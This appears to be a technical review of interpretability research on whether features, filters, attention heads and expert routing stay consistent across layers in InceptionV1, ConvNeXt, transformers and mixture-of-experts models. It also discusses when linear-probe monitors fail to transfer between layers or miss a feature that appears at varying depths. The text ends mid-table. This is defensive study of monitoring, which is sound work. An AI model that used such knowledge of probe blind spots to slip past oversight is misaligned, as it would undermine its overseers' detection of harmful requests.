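The two InceptionV1 examples conflict with the idea that each type of branch keeps the same speciality across layers. Mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with the same image resolution and fairly similar features, yet the 5×5 branch specialises in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b. Voss and colleagues report no curves in the mixed3a branch and no colour in the mixed3b branch.

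They raised this contrast to answer a different objection, that curves may gather in the 5×5 branches because a curve detector needs a wide view. Those branches have the largest filters as well as the fewest channels. They reply that if filter size were the whole explanation, the two branches should have similar specialities. This is a reasonable reply, but it also means that the pair is a counterexample to consistency by type.

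Examining later blocks requires a way to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs on the early layers and found curve features at angles that no single neuron covered. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different directions was mainly a combination of three features, one for each direction and one for both. To save computation, Gorton trained the SAE for mixed3b on the 5×5 branch alone, reasoning that features were probably confined to the branch with the most suitable filter size. An SAE trained this way can find new curve features in that branch but cannot show whether the other branches contain any.

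Bozoukov therefore trained TopK SAEs on whole blocks, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE kept 32 features active per activation and had 16 times as many features as the block had channels, or 8,192 for a block with 512. It trained on about a billion activations from the ten positions with the largest activations in each ImageNet image, which avoided training mostly on plain backgrounds. Bozoukov then inspected what the features responded to and how much of each decoder vector lay in each branch.

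The table combines these results with those of Voss and colleagues for the earlier blocks. It also gives the share of a decoder vector's norm that would lie in the 5×5 branch if the vector pointed in a random direction.

| Block | Channels in 5×5 branch | Chance share, squared norm | Chance share, unsquared norm | Main speciality reported for the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | 12.5% | 35% | Colour versus black and white |
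| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20.0% | 45% | Curves, with many boundary, eye and fur detectors |
| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | 9.4% | 31% | Complex shapes and 3D geometry |
| mixed4b | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% | A mixture of animal poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12.1% | 35% | Animal parts and particular species |
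| mixed4e | 128 of 832 | 15.4% | 39% | Particular species |

From mixed4b on, the 5×5 branches all specialise in features related to animals. Before that, their speciality changes from one layer to the next. Colour features also change branch. The colour detectors of mixed3a were in the 5×5 branch, but in mixed4d Bozoukov found that colour features tend to have a large share of their norm in the 1×1 branch.

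Even the run of four animal branches is modest evidence. If animal features cluster in one branch of each block, and each of the four branches is equally likely, the chance that mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e all agree with mixed4b is $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. The run would be suggestive if someone had predicted it, but Bozoukov identified it after inspecting the features.

"Animal" is also a broad category. It includes both a feature for animals facing left and a feature for white fur, but a probe trained to detect one would be of little use for detecting the other. Bozoukov describes a progression from poses to general animal features to species, so the subject area recurs more than any particular feature does.

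Bozoukov offers two further pieces of evidence. The first is a circuit, a set of features in successive layers that influence one another. It starts in mixed4b with features for animals facing left and right, which contribute to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. That feature in turn contributes to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Throughout the circuit, the 5×5 branch contributes more to each feature than any other branch. This is a plausible example of how one 5×5 branch could influence the next, but a single circuit cannot show that such connections are more common between branches of the same type than between those of different types.

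The second is a pair of maps made with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together when it arranges high-dimensional points on a plane. In both mixed4b and mixed4c, the decoder vectors of animal features formed a ring around the others, though only the mixed4c map had a cluster near the top. These similar shapes are weak evidence, because UMAP lays out each map separately and two sets of quite different features can produce similar rings. Correlating the features' activations on the same images would have tested directly whether the two blocks represent the same things.

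The images Bozoukov used to interpret the features may also be somewhat unreliable. Bozoukov and Gorton both used a software library called Lucent to generate images that strongly activate a feature. Gorton corrected a normalisation step in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 that differed slightly from the original and significantly changed the model's behaviour. Bozoukov does not say whether the later study included this correction. The broad pattern may hold even without it, since Bozoukov also checked features against real photographs.

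### Is 40% a lot?

The circuit's face feature is the one mentioned earlier, which has "around 40%" of its norm in the 5×5 branch of mixed4c. Bozoukov takes this as a sign that the feature is specialised in that branch, but does not say whether the 40% is a share of the norm or of the squared norm.

In 512 dimensions, the squared share of a random vector has a mean of 12.5% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A squared share of 40% is 13 standard deviations above the mean, so chance could not plausibly explain it. But if 40% is the unsquared share, the squared share is 16%, which is less than two standard deviations above the mean. About one random vector in twenty would reach 16%, so an SAE with 8,192 random features would have about 400 that do.

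The figures for mixed4d are more convincing. Bozoukov reports that features for animal parts have shares between 0.4 and 0.6 in the 5×5 branch. If these are squared shares, they are three to five times the chance level. If they are unsquared, they correspond to squared shares of 16% to 36%. The lower end would again be close to chance, but the upper end would be three times as high. Either way, some of these features are probably concentrated in the branch.

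Random directions are a crude standard of comparison, though, because features of every kind concentrate in a branch with large activations. Bozoukov has no null model, an estimate of what the measurements would look like without specialisation. One way to build it would be to label features as animal or non-animal without looking at their branches, compare the two groups' average shares, and repeat the comparison with the labels shuffled.

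A test of consistency across layers would need a further step. One could match features in mixed4b and mixed4c by the images that activate them, note the branch that contributes most to each, and count how often the types agree. Some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose each branch attracted features in proportion to its channels. Mixed4b has 160, 224, 64 and 64 channels in its 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches, and mixed4c has 128, 256, 64 and 64. Two unrelated features would then be in the same type of branch with probability

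$$\frac{160 \times 128 + 224 \times 256 + 64 \times 64 + 64 \times 64}{512^2} \approx 0.33.$$

So a study that found agreement in a third of the matched pairs would have found nothing.

Even a positive result would leave the cause unclear, because the 5×5 branches differ from the 1×1 and 3×3 branches in both filter size and number of channels. The pooling branches offer a partial control that Bozoukov did not use. From mixed4b to mixed4e, they have the same number of channels as the 5×5 branches but work differently. If branches specialise because they have few channels, the pooling branches should specialise just as sharply.

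The cause determines how far the pattern should extend. If 5×5 filters suit animal features, the 5×5 branch has the same advantage in every block, and the pattern should survive retraining. If the clusters come from the feedback loop alone, agreement between blocks is partly luck, and the animal features might form elsewhere after retraining. Bozoukov studied a single trained network, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

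Even if feature placement were perfectly consistent by type, a monitor would not transfer between these blocks. A linear probe trained on mixed3b has 480 weights, but mixed4a has 512 channels, so the probe cannot compute a score there. Mixed4b and mixed4c both have 512 channels, but channel 150, counting from the start of the 1×1 branch, belongs to the 1×1 branch in mixed4b and to the 3×3 branch in mixed4c. Bozoukov suggests that mixed4c may copy some features from mixed4b. InceptionV1 has no residual stream to carry a channel forward unchanged, so any such copy would pass through learned weights, which could put it in any channel.

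### Eight filters for a whole network

Repeated filters are far easier to demonstrate in depthwise-separable networks, which split an ordinary convolution into two steps. The depthwise step applies one spatial filter to each channel, and the pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position. For $C$ input channels, $C$ output channels and $k \times k$ filters, this reduces the number of weights from $k^2C^2$ to $k^2C + C^2$ (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*). With 96 channels and 7×7 filters, the number falls from 451,584 to 13,920.

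In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million trained depthwise filters in each of two sizes. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number and rebuild the filter from it, so that similar filters received similar numbers. Most filters fell into a few groups. Some had a bright centre and a dark surround, or the reverse, like the difference between a narrow and a wide Gaussian blur. Others measured how fast the input changed in one direction, and another group was cross-shaped.

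These groups covered 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern image classifier, and 95% in its predecessor. They covered 81% in the smallest version of HorNet, which has a rather different design, and 57% in another network, ConvMixer. The groups appeared at every depth, but not in equal numbers. In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround filters dominated the early layers, and crosses made up nearly all the common patterns in the last. The researchers saw no comparable patterns in ordinary convolutions, the kind InceptionV1 uses.

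The same team then tested whether the filters were interchangeable. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half, moved its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on the natural half. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one trained normally. Randomly shuffling the filters across layers before freezing them lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Repeating the filters from the first three layers throughout the network gave 86.9%.

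Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) reduced the set further, to eight filters, in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They started with 50 candidate filters sampled from an autoencoder and replaced every trained filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest approximation $ax + b$, where $x$ is a candidate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. They then removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight remained. A second search around the best candidates produced the final eight.

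The table shows two tests of these eight filters on ImageNet. In the first, the researchers substituted them into trained networks without further training. In the second, they trained new networks with the eight filters frozen from the start.

| Network | Number of learned filters | Trained network | After substituting the eight | Trained normally | Trained with the eight frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
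| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | – | – |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

(The trained ConvNeXt networks in the third column had an extra stage of pretraining that those in the fifth lacked.)

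Eight random filters reduced accuracy to 1% or less in the substitution test, but this is a weak comparison because random filters differ greatly from anything the networks had learned. A stronger comparison used ten filters spaced evenly across the autoencoder's range. With these, the ConvNeXt V2 networks scored between 1% and 23%, while HorNet scored 66% to 70%. The choice of filters therefore matters even among those that resemble trained ones.

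Substituting the eight filters for the learned ones shows that the two are close enough for a trained network to keep most of its accuracy. Training with the eight frozen shows that they are sufficient, but other small sets might be too. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight with idealised filters derived from mathematical formulas and got almost the same accuracy as with learned filters. In their account, four of the eight compare neighbouring pixels, two measure change across a wider area, one sharpens and one blurs. These are among the most basic operations in image processing, so it is not surprising that trained networks use them at every depth.

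### The same filter on different inputs

A repeated filter is not a repeated feature, because what a filter detects depends on the channel it receives. In a depthwise-separable layer, output channel $i$ is

$$Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j),$$

where $X_j$ is input channel $j$, $K_j$ is its spatial filter, $*$ stands for convolution and $W_{ij}$ is a learned mixing weight. Take a filter that subtracts each value from its neighbour on the right. Applied to a row of brightness values 0, 0, 1, 1, it gives 0, 1, 0 and marks the edge of a bright area. Suppose that a channel in a later layer measures the presence of fur and has the values 0, 1, 1, 0. The same filter gives 1, 0, −1 and marks where the fur begins and ends. The filters are identical, but one output is about light and the other about animals.

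The mixing weights then combine many filter outputs, so two layers with the same filters and inputs could still compute different features. For example, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes an architecture in which every input channel passes through the same ten frozen filters (five patterns and their negatives), and a learned pointwise step combines the results. Because the filters are the same for every channel, they carry no information about what a channel represents.

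The shuffling experiment supports the same conclusion. Babaiee and colleagues could move filters to other layers and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, provided they trained the other weights afterwards. If a filter can work in almost any layer, its presence in a particular layer is weak evidence about which features that layer contains.

Babaiee and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, freezing the pointwise weights and training everything else. Accuracy generally fell, even when the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same dataset. They caution against concluding from this that the specialised features reside in the pointwise weights, because weights trained together may depend on one another so closely that freezing some of them makes the rest hard to train. A drop that occurs even without a change of dataset is hard to attribute to specialisation for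 the original dataset.

The connections between ConvNeXt's blocks, rather than its filters, could help a monitor. Each block adds its output to its input, as in a transformer, so channel 7 after one block feeds directly into channel 7 after the next. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, this holds within each of its four stages, which have 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks. Between stages, another convolution mixes the channels and doubles their number, so the channel indices no longer correspond.

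## Dense transformers: features in the residual stream, attention and MLPs

ConvNeXt's channels keep their numbering only within a stage, because the convolutions between stages mix them. A transformer's residual stream, by contrast, keeps the same dimensions from the first layer to the last, so researchers can compare directions in any two layers. They can also ask whether a feature was already in the stream or came from the attention block or the MLP. They have found many features in language models that last for several layers, but the number depends on the model, the SAEs and how close a match they require.

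### How the stream preserves features, and how it loses them

Let $d$ be the direction of a feature at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and let $u_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream. At a later layer $m$, the component along $d$ is

$$d \cdot x_m = d \cdot x_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{m} d \cdot u_k.$$

If the later layers add nothing along $d$, the feature keeps its full strength. Updates unrelated to the feature add little along $d$. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, for example, an update of length 100 in a random direction typically has a component of about 2 along any given $d$.

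But real updates are not random, because each block computes its output from the stream. A block that responds to a feature can subtract it from the stream. It can also write the same information along a new direction, which later blocks use instead.

A feature can fade even if no block removes it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that activation vectors get longer, on average, as they pass through the layers. If a feature keeps a strength of 10 while the whole vector grows from length 50 to length 200, its share of the length falls from 20% to 5%. Each block first applies a LayerNorm, the rescaling step mentioned earlier, which brings every vector to a common scale (*MoRFI*, 2026), so later blocks respond less to the feature.

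A linear probe on the raw stream still receives the full 10, but the rest of the vector has grown about fourfold and can add noise to the probe's score.

Lawson and colleagues also compared each token's activations in adjacent layers, after subtracting each layer's average. The cosine similarity was higher in larger models, which suggests that their neighbouring layers have more in common. But it is weak evidence about any single feature, because deleting a feature that makes up 20% of a vector's length leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is still 0.98.

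### Tracing each feature to its source

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) investigates where each feature of Gemma 2 2B comes from. It is the closest transformer counterpart to Bozoukov's work on the branches of InceptionV1.

Each of the model's 26 layers has four points where an SAE can be trained: the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream leaving the layer. For the stream and the MLPs, Laptev and colleagues used Google DeepMind's public SAEs, with about 16,000 features each. The public attention SAEs take their input from a different point in the block, with 2,048 dimensions instead of 2,304, so the team trained its own.

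They then took each feature in the outgoing stream and found its highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector at each of the other three points. The pattern of similarities suggests where the feature came from.

| Similarity to incoming stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: already present, then modified by a block |
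| Low | High | Newborn: created by a block in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The thresholds for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer.

To check the method on real text, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, short stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each sample. For every feature active on those tokens, they recorded which of its three best matches were also active. If only the MLP match was active, for example, they labelled the feature "From MLP". These labels generally agreed with the cosine similarities. Features labelled "From MLP" tended to have a high similarity to the MLP output and a low one to the incoming stream.

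The mixture of labels changed with depth, and Laptev and colleagues divide the model into three ranges:

- **Layers 0–5.** The origin of many features is uncertain. Features with no active match are common, and so are those that match only the incoming stream.
- **Layers 6–15.** The proportions are fairly stable.
- **Layers 16–25.** The share of features carried over begins to rise. The share that come from the MLP alone has a bump at layer 18 and then falls, so the last layers seem to create fewer new features.

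Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, showed a similar pattern with ranges of 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31.

Some of the uncertainty in the first range may come from the SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues list the average number of active features in the standard SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It varies widely in layers 0 to 5 (102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68), then stays between 69 and 83 until layer 24. Two SAEs that use very different numbers of features will represent even similar activations differently. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to SAEs whose feature counts varied less between layers, their matches predicted the next layer's activations significantly better. If Laptev and colleagues used the standard set, the range they call uncertain ends almost exactly where the feature counts stabilize. The SAEs can't explain all of the uncertainty, because Llama also has an early range, and its SAEs were trained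 with TopK, which fixes the number of active features.

It is also unclear from the results how many features come from attention and how many from MLPs. Few features in Gemma came from attention, but many in Llama did. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention SAEs were undertrained and expect the Llama proportions to be more accurate.

### Following and removing a feature

Laptev and colleagues repeated the matching layer after layer to build "flow graphs" that follow a feature through the model. One graph ends in a layer-24 feature for particle physics. At layer 7, that feature's ancestor has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its best match in the incoming stream, a feature for dark matter. At layer 17, the stream feature has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories, but 0.48 with its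 best match in the incoming stream.

The subject is physics throughout, but the direction changes by 61° (a cosine of 0.48). A probe along the layer-16 direction would register less than half the strength of the layer-17 feature, and any other features along that direction would still add noise.

A feature's subject can also change from layer to layer. A graph that ends in a feature for mentions of London passes through features about fashion in the first half of the model. Laptev and colleagues think this may explain an earlier finding that artificially strengthening the London feature made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. A chain of good matches can therefore connect two features that a monitor would need to distinguish.

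They next tested whether the matches are causal. They selected active features at layers 6, 12 and 18 and removed each one's predecessor from the activation $h$ at the same token, replacing $h$ with $h - a v$, where $v$ is the predecessor's decoder vector and $a$ is the predecessor's activation. They then checked whether the later feature was still active at the end of the layer.

Removing a feature's best match was much more effective at switching it off than removing one chosen at random from its five best, and the effect was largest for features with only one active predecessor. When a feature had matches in both the residual stream and a block, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Even then the feature often stayed active, so the method misses some causes.

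Part of the success follows from geometry. If the two features have a cosine of $c$, subtracting $a v$ reduces the stream's component along the later feature by $ac$, even if the layer does nothing. The test shows that the layer usually does not restore what was removed, but it is weaker evidence that the layer transforms one feature into the other.

These results support part of the first premise. In the later layers of Gemma and Llama, many features in the stream have an active counterpart one layer earlier. But the most common label overall in Gemma was "From nowhere", which means the feature had no active match. A feature's label also depends on the token. A feature that came from attention alone on one token had a 45% chance of also having a match in the incoming stream when it appeared on other tokens.

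Laptev and colleagues also did not test correspondence by component type. They show how often MLPs introduce features at each depth, but not whether MLPs in different layers, such as 8 and 14, introduce similar features. Testing this would require matching MLP features across layers and comparing the results with matches between MLP and attention features.

### Five layers or one

Two results from 2024 seem to conflict. In the first, which Laptev and colleagues build on, Balagansky and colleagues found that matched features in Gemma 2 keep similar meanings for about five layers. This figure comes from features in layers 10, 12 and 20, and the SAEs' shared random seed may have inflated it. When a language model compared written descriptions of each matched pair, it rated almost none of the early-layer pairs as having the same meaning.

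Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, renumbered the features according to the matching, and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, the model predicted text almost as well as before. But it did at least as well without matching, when the previous layer's activation was simply encoded and decoded with that layer's own SAE. Much of the success therefore comes from how little one layer changes the stream.

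Lawson and colleagues avoided matching features across layers by training a single SAE on the activations of every layer. They treated each layer's activation as a separate training example, so a feature had the same decoder vector at every layer. For any one prompt, many features were active at only one layer, and that layer differed from prompt to prompt. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

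To quantify this, they treated the layer at which a feature is active as a random variable, weighted by the strength of the activation. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance of the layer is 0 for each token alone and 9 across the two tokens. In the models they tested, including Pythia, the average variance for one feature across all tokens was 54–88% of the variance across all features, so most features could appear over a wide range of layers. The variance for a single token was about 1–10% of the variance for the same feature across tokens.

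The low figure for single tokens is compatible with features that last for five layers. In a model with 24 layers, a feature that is equally likely to appear at any layer has a layer-index variance of $(24^2 - 1)/12 \approx 48$. If a single token activates it equally in five consecutive layers, the variance for that token is $(5^2 - 1)/12 = 2$. The ratio is about 4%, well within the reported range. The plots for single prompts show many features active at only one layer, but the variance ratios alone don't establish this.

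The studies also measure different things. A match between decoder vectors means that two SAEs have a similar direction in their dictionaries, but the two features may not be active on the same token. Laptev and colleagues checked whether they were, and the large number of features with no active match fits Lawson and colleagues' result quite well.

A third reason is that the shared SAE rescales each activation to a standard size and keeps only its 32 strongest features. As the residual stream grows, a feature that keeps its strength becomes relatively weaker and can drop out of the top 32, even though it is still present. A linear probe, which has no such cutoff, might still detect it.

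The evidence is against another possible explanation, that coordinates change between layers. If each layer used slightly different axes for the same feature, the shared SAE would need a separate, nearly identical decoder vector for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for such near-copies and found few. On average, a decoder vector's closest neighbour in the same SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.28.

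They also used the tuned lens, which converts each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates using a linear map plus a constant, fitted separately for each layer. They expected this to make features active in more layers. For single tokens, activity spread out somewhat relative to the feature's total spread, but across tokens the variance fell to 37–41% of the total, and the overall pattern changed little. This suggests that a simple change of axes is not the main cause, although the tuned lens is fitted to reproduce the model's final predictions and may align other information poorly.

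A monitor can miss a feature that appears at different layers for different tokens, even when the feature's direction stays fixed. For example, if the feature for a harmful request appears at layer 8 for some prompts and layer 15 for others, a probe that reads only layer 8 will miss some harmful requests. Applying the same probe at both layers would help, provided its threshold suits both.

### A transformer with few matching features

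*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found almost no persistence of features across layers in Geneformer, a transformer whose tokens are genes and which was trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 features on the residual stream after each of the model's 18 layers and counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

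Only 2–3% of features matched a feature in the adjacent layer. Of the features in layer 0, 114 had a match in layer 1, 67 in layer 4 and 10 in layer 8, and none had a match in layer 12 or later. Kendiukhov could link 60% of the short-lived layer-0 features to known biological functions or pathways, but only 4% of those that lasted for four to ten layers.

The contrast with language models is partly due to the threshold. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required a cosine similarity of only 0.3 when comparing adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

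| Model | Layers compared | Cosine required | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 84% |
| GPT-2 Small | Later pairs | 0.3 | 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Later pairs | 0.3 | Over 95% |
| Geneformer | Adjacent pairs | 0.7 | 2–3% |

A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of 73°, so two "matching" features can be closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Cho and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is three times the average similarity of two random features. But the average is too low a baseline for a best match, because the closest of 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given vector.

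Cho and colleagues' second measure shows how lenient the threshold is. For each layer, they found the 50-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation among the decoder vectors, then measured how well the subspaces of adjacent layers align, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, barely above the roughly 0.22 expected for two random subspaces, and above 0.9 for most later pairs. In Gemma, where random subspaces would score about 0.13, it rose from 0.23 to an average of only 0.51 after layer 5, even though over 95% of features in those later layers had a match.

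The first transition is unusual in both models. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, and found 91% of GPT-2's in layer 0. This fits the idea that the first layer mainly represents the identity of each token, before attention has brought in much context. Layer 0 is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how many layers features usually last, and Kendiukhov measured all the figures for non-adjacent layers from there. However, the low match rate between adjacent layers held throughout the model.

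Geneformer's low match rate between layers may also be due to too little SAE training. Kendiukhov trained each SAE with five passes over a million activations. Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B show that so little training can produce a match rate as low as Geneformer's even between two SAEs for the same layer. The models and SAEs differ, so this result may not carry over to Geneformer. Geneformer's SAEs did reconstruct activations well, explaining 77–85% of the variance, but that doesn't rule out undertraining as a cause.

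Kendiukhov does not report the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same Geneformer layer from different random seeds, a baseline that would settle this.

Cho and colleagues give another reason to suspect SAEs. They deleted single-word features from the residual stream and used the logit lens to see how far the word fell in the model's ranking of possible tokens at the same layer. In Gemma 3 1B, the word stayed near its original rank after 91% of deletions with Google DeepMind's SAEs, but after 68% with SAEs from another source. The SAEs must account for the difference, so findings about a feature's role may not carry over from one SAE to another, even on the same model.

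Geneformer may in fact rewrite its features at every layer. Kendiukhov also looked for features in distant layers that are active at the same positions. Between 97% and 99.8% of features had at least one partner five or six layers later that coincided with them at least eight times as often as expected by chance. The information may therefore continue along new directions. If so, a probe trained at the later layer would detect it, but one frozen from an earlier layer would not.

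This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because each feature had thousands of possible partners and needed to match only one. In addition, each position is a gene, so two features that respond to the same gene will coincide even if they represent different things about it. Separating the effects of model, SAE and threshold would require training the same kind of SAE on Geneformer and on a language model, with equal amounts of data. The match rates would then have to be reported at several thresholds, alongside the rate for two SAEs trained on the same layer.

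### Attention heads that recur

An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. Researchers can often classify heads by their behaviour without an SAE.

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences: if "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", it attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" again. In the usual account, a previous-token head first marks the earlier "B" as having followed an "A", and an induction head in a later layer uses that mark to find it. This is a reason to expect previous-token heads in earlier layers than induction heads.

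The table gives the positions of both types in several models, with layer numbers as in each paper.

| Model | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 heads, layers 2–6 | 16 heads, layers 5–11 | *The Anxiety of Influence* |
| A model with latent attention | Layers 1–5 | 5 heads, all in layer 12 | *Through the Bottleneck* |
| GPT-2 124M, trained on other data | Strongest in layer 6 | 5 heads, layers 7–8 | Xu |
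| Pythia 1B | One example in layer 3 | One example in layer 4 | Xu |

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) also identifies three heads in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 Small that test whether a token has already occurred in the text. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that computes its attention from compressed vectors shared by all the heads in a layer. The paper suggests that this may force the induction heads into one layer, but the hypothesis is based on that model alone.

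*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) provides the widest comparison. Xu measured each head's attention to the relevant earlier position as a multiple of what that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Xu then deleted the heads that exceeded a threshold, usually 50 times the even share. As a control, Xu also deleted random heads from the same layers. In every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, a group of three to six heads was necessary for continuing repeated sequences or for a similar retrieval task.

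The same types of attention head recur across models, but in different layers. The strongest previous-token head was in layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 model, layer 3 of Pythia 160M (also 12 layers) and layer 5 of Pythia 410M (24 layers). Relative depth therefore only roughly predicts where a given type of head will appear.

Xu also reports that a constant 17–19% of heads are specialised in models from 124 to 410 million parameters. The method partly explains this consistency, because Xu classified only the 30 top-ranked heads out of 144, or 80 out of 384, which capped the share at about 21% in every model. A second method, which set a noise threshold for each model, gave 18% for both Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but 26% for Pythia 1B, 5% for OLMo 1B and 27% for OLMoE.

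Retraining can move a function to quite different layers. Xu trained an eight-layer model six times from different random seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one model, retrieval depended mostly on four heads in layer 0. Deleting them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, whereas deleting all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In the other five models, the heads that stood out were all in layers 5 to 7.

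In one of those five, however, deleting the layer-0 heads with the same numbers as those in the first model also cut accuracy from 53% to 25%. Xu concludes that the two models use the same heads in layer 0. But head numbers, like expert numbers, do not correspond across separately trained models. Xu also does not report deleting other layer-0 heads in this model as a control, so the drop may reflect general damage to the layer.

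The set of induction heads looks more stable when a single model continues training. Xu trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on one collection of web text, then continued training it on another for about half a billion tokens. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the continued training. Both collections are English web text, so the change in data was mild.

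*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found another recurring type of head, which turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". These heads occurred in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including some from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. The strongest in Pythia 1.4B was in layer 12, and its inputs shared a code for position in a sequence. A linear probe trained to recover the last digit of numbers from the output of the first MLP also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 other items, such as days, months and letters. The probe transferred to new kinds of input, but Gould and colleagues did not test it on another layer.

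Attention heads in the same layer can produce very different outputs, so naming a layer's attention block as the source of a feature doesn't locate it precisely. *HydraHead* (2026) compares the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3 1.7B, a model with 28 layers. Most layers contained at least one pair of heads with nearly perpendicular outputs, and heads in the same layer often favoured different next tokens. A probe trained on one head's output may therefore fail on another head in that layer. A probe on the residual stream is less likely to fail this way because it reads the sum of all the heads' contributions. It can work no matter which head supplied the feature, provided the feature's direction is the same.

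Xu's set of models includes OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that runs eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. Its attention blocks have no experts, and the usual test found four induction heads in them, much as in the dense models.

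## Mixture-of-experts models: experts, routers and paths

Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and arbitrary expert numbers, so comparing expert numbers can't reveal consistency across layers. Researchers have instead looked for it in the routing signal, which is the part of the residual stream that determines which experts run, and in paths, the sequences of experts that process a token from layer to layer.

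### What a router can detect

A router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix, so it responds to some directions in the residual stream and not to others. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split the vector into two perpendicular parts. Let $W_l$ be the router matrix of layer $l$, with one row per expert. They compute its singular value decomposition, keep the columns of $V_l$ that have non-zero singular values, and project the vector onto them:

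$$W_l = U_l \Sigma_l V_l^\top, \qquad h_l^{\text{vis}} = V_l V_l^\top h_l, \qquad h_l^{\text{inv}} = h_l - h_l^{\text{vis}}.$$

The columns of $V_l$ span the same space as the rows of the router, so $W_l h_l^{\text{inv}} = 0$. The invisible part cannot affect the choice of expert in that layer, but the chosen experts receive it as input.

Suppose a stream has three dimensions and a router's rows for its two experts are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The vector $h = (2, -1, 5)$ has visible part $(2, -1, 0)$ and invisible part $(0, 0, 5)$, and the experts' scores are 2 and 1. If we change the 5 to 500, both scores stay the same.

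The visible part has at most one dimension per expert, or 64 of 2,048 dimensions in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict which expert would get the highest score, in this layer or the next. They tested six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the vector | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
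|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | 99% | 35% |
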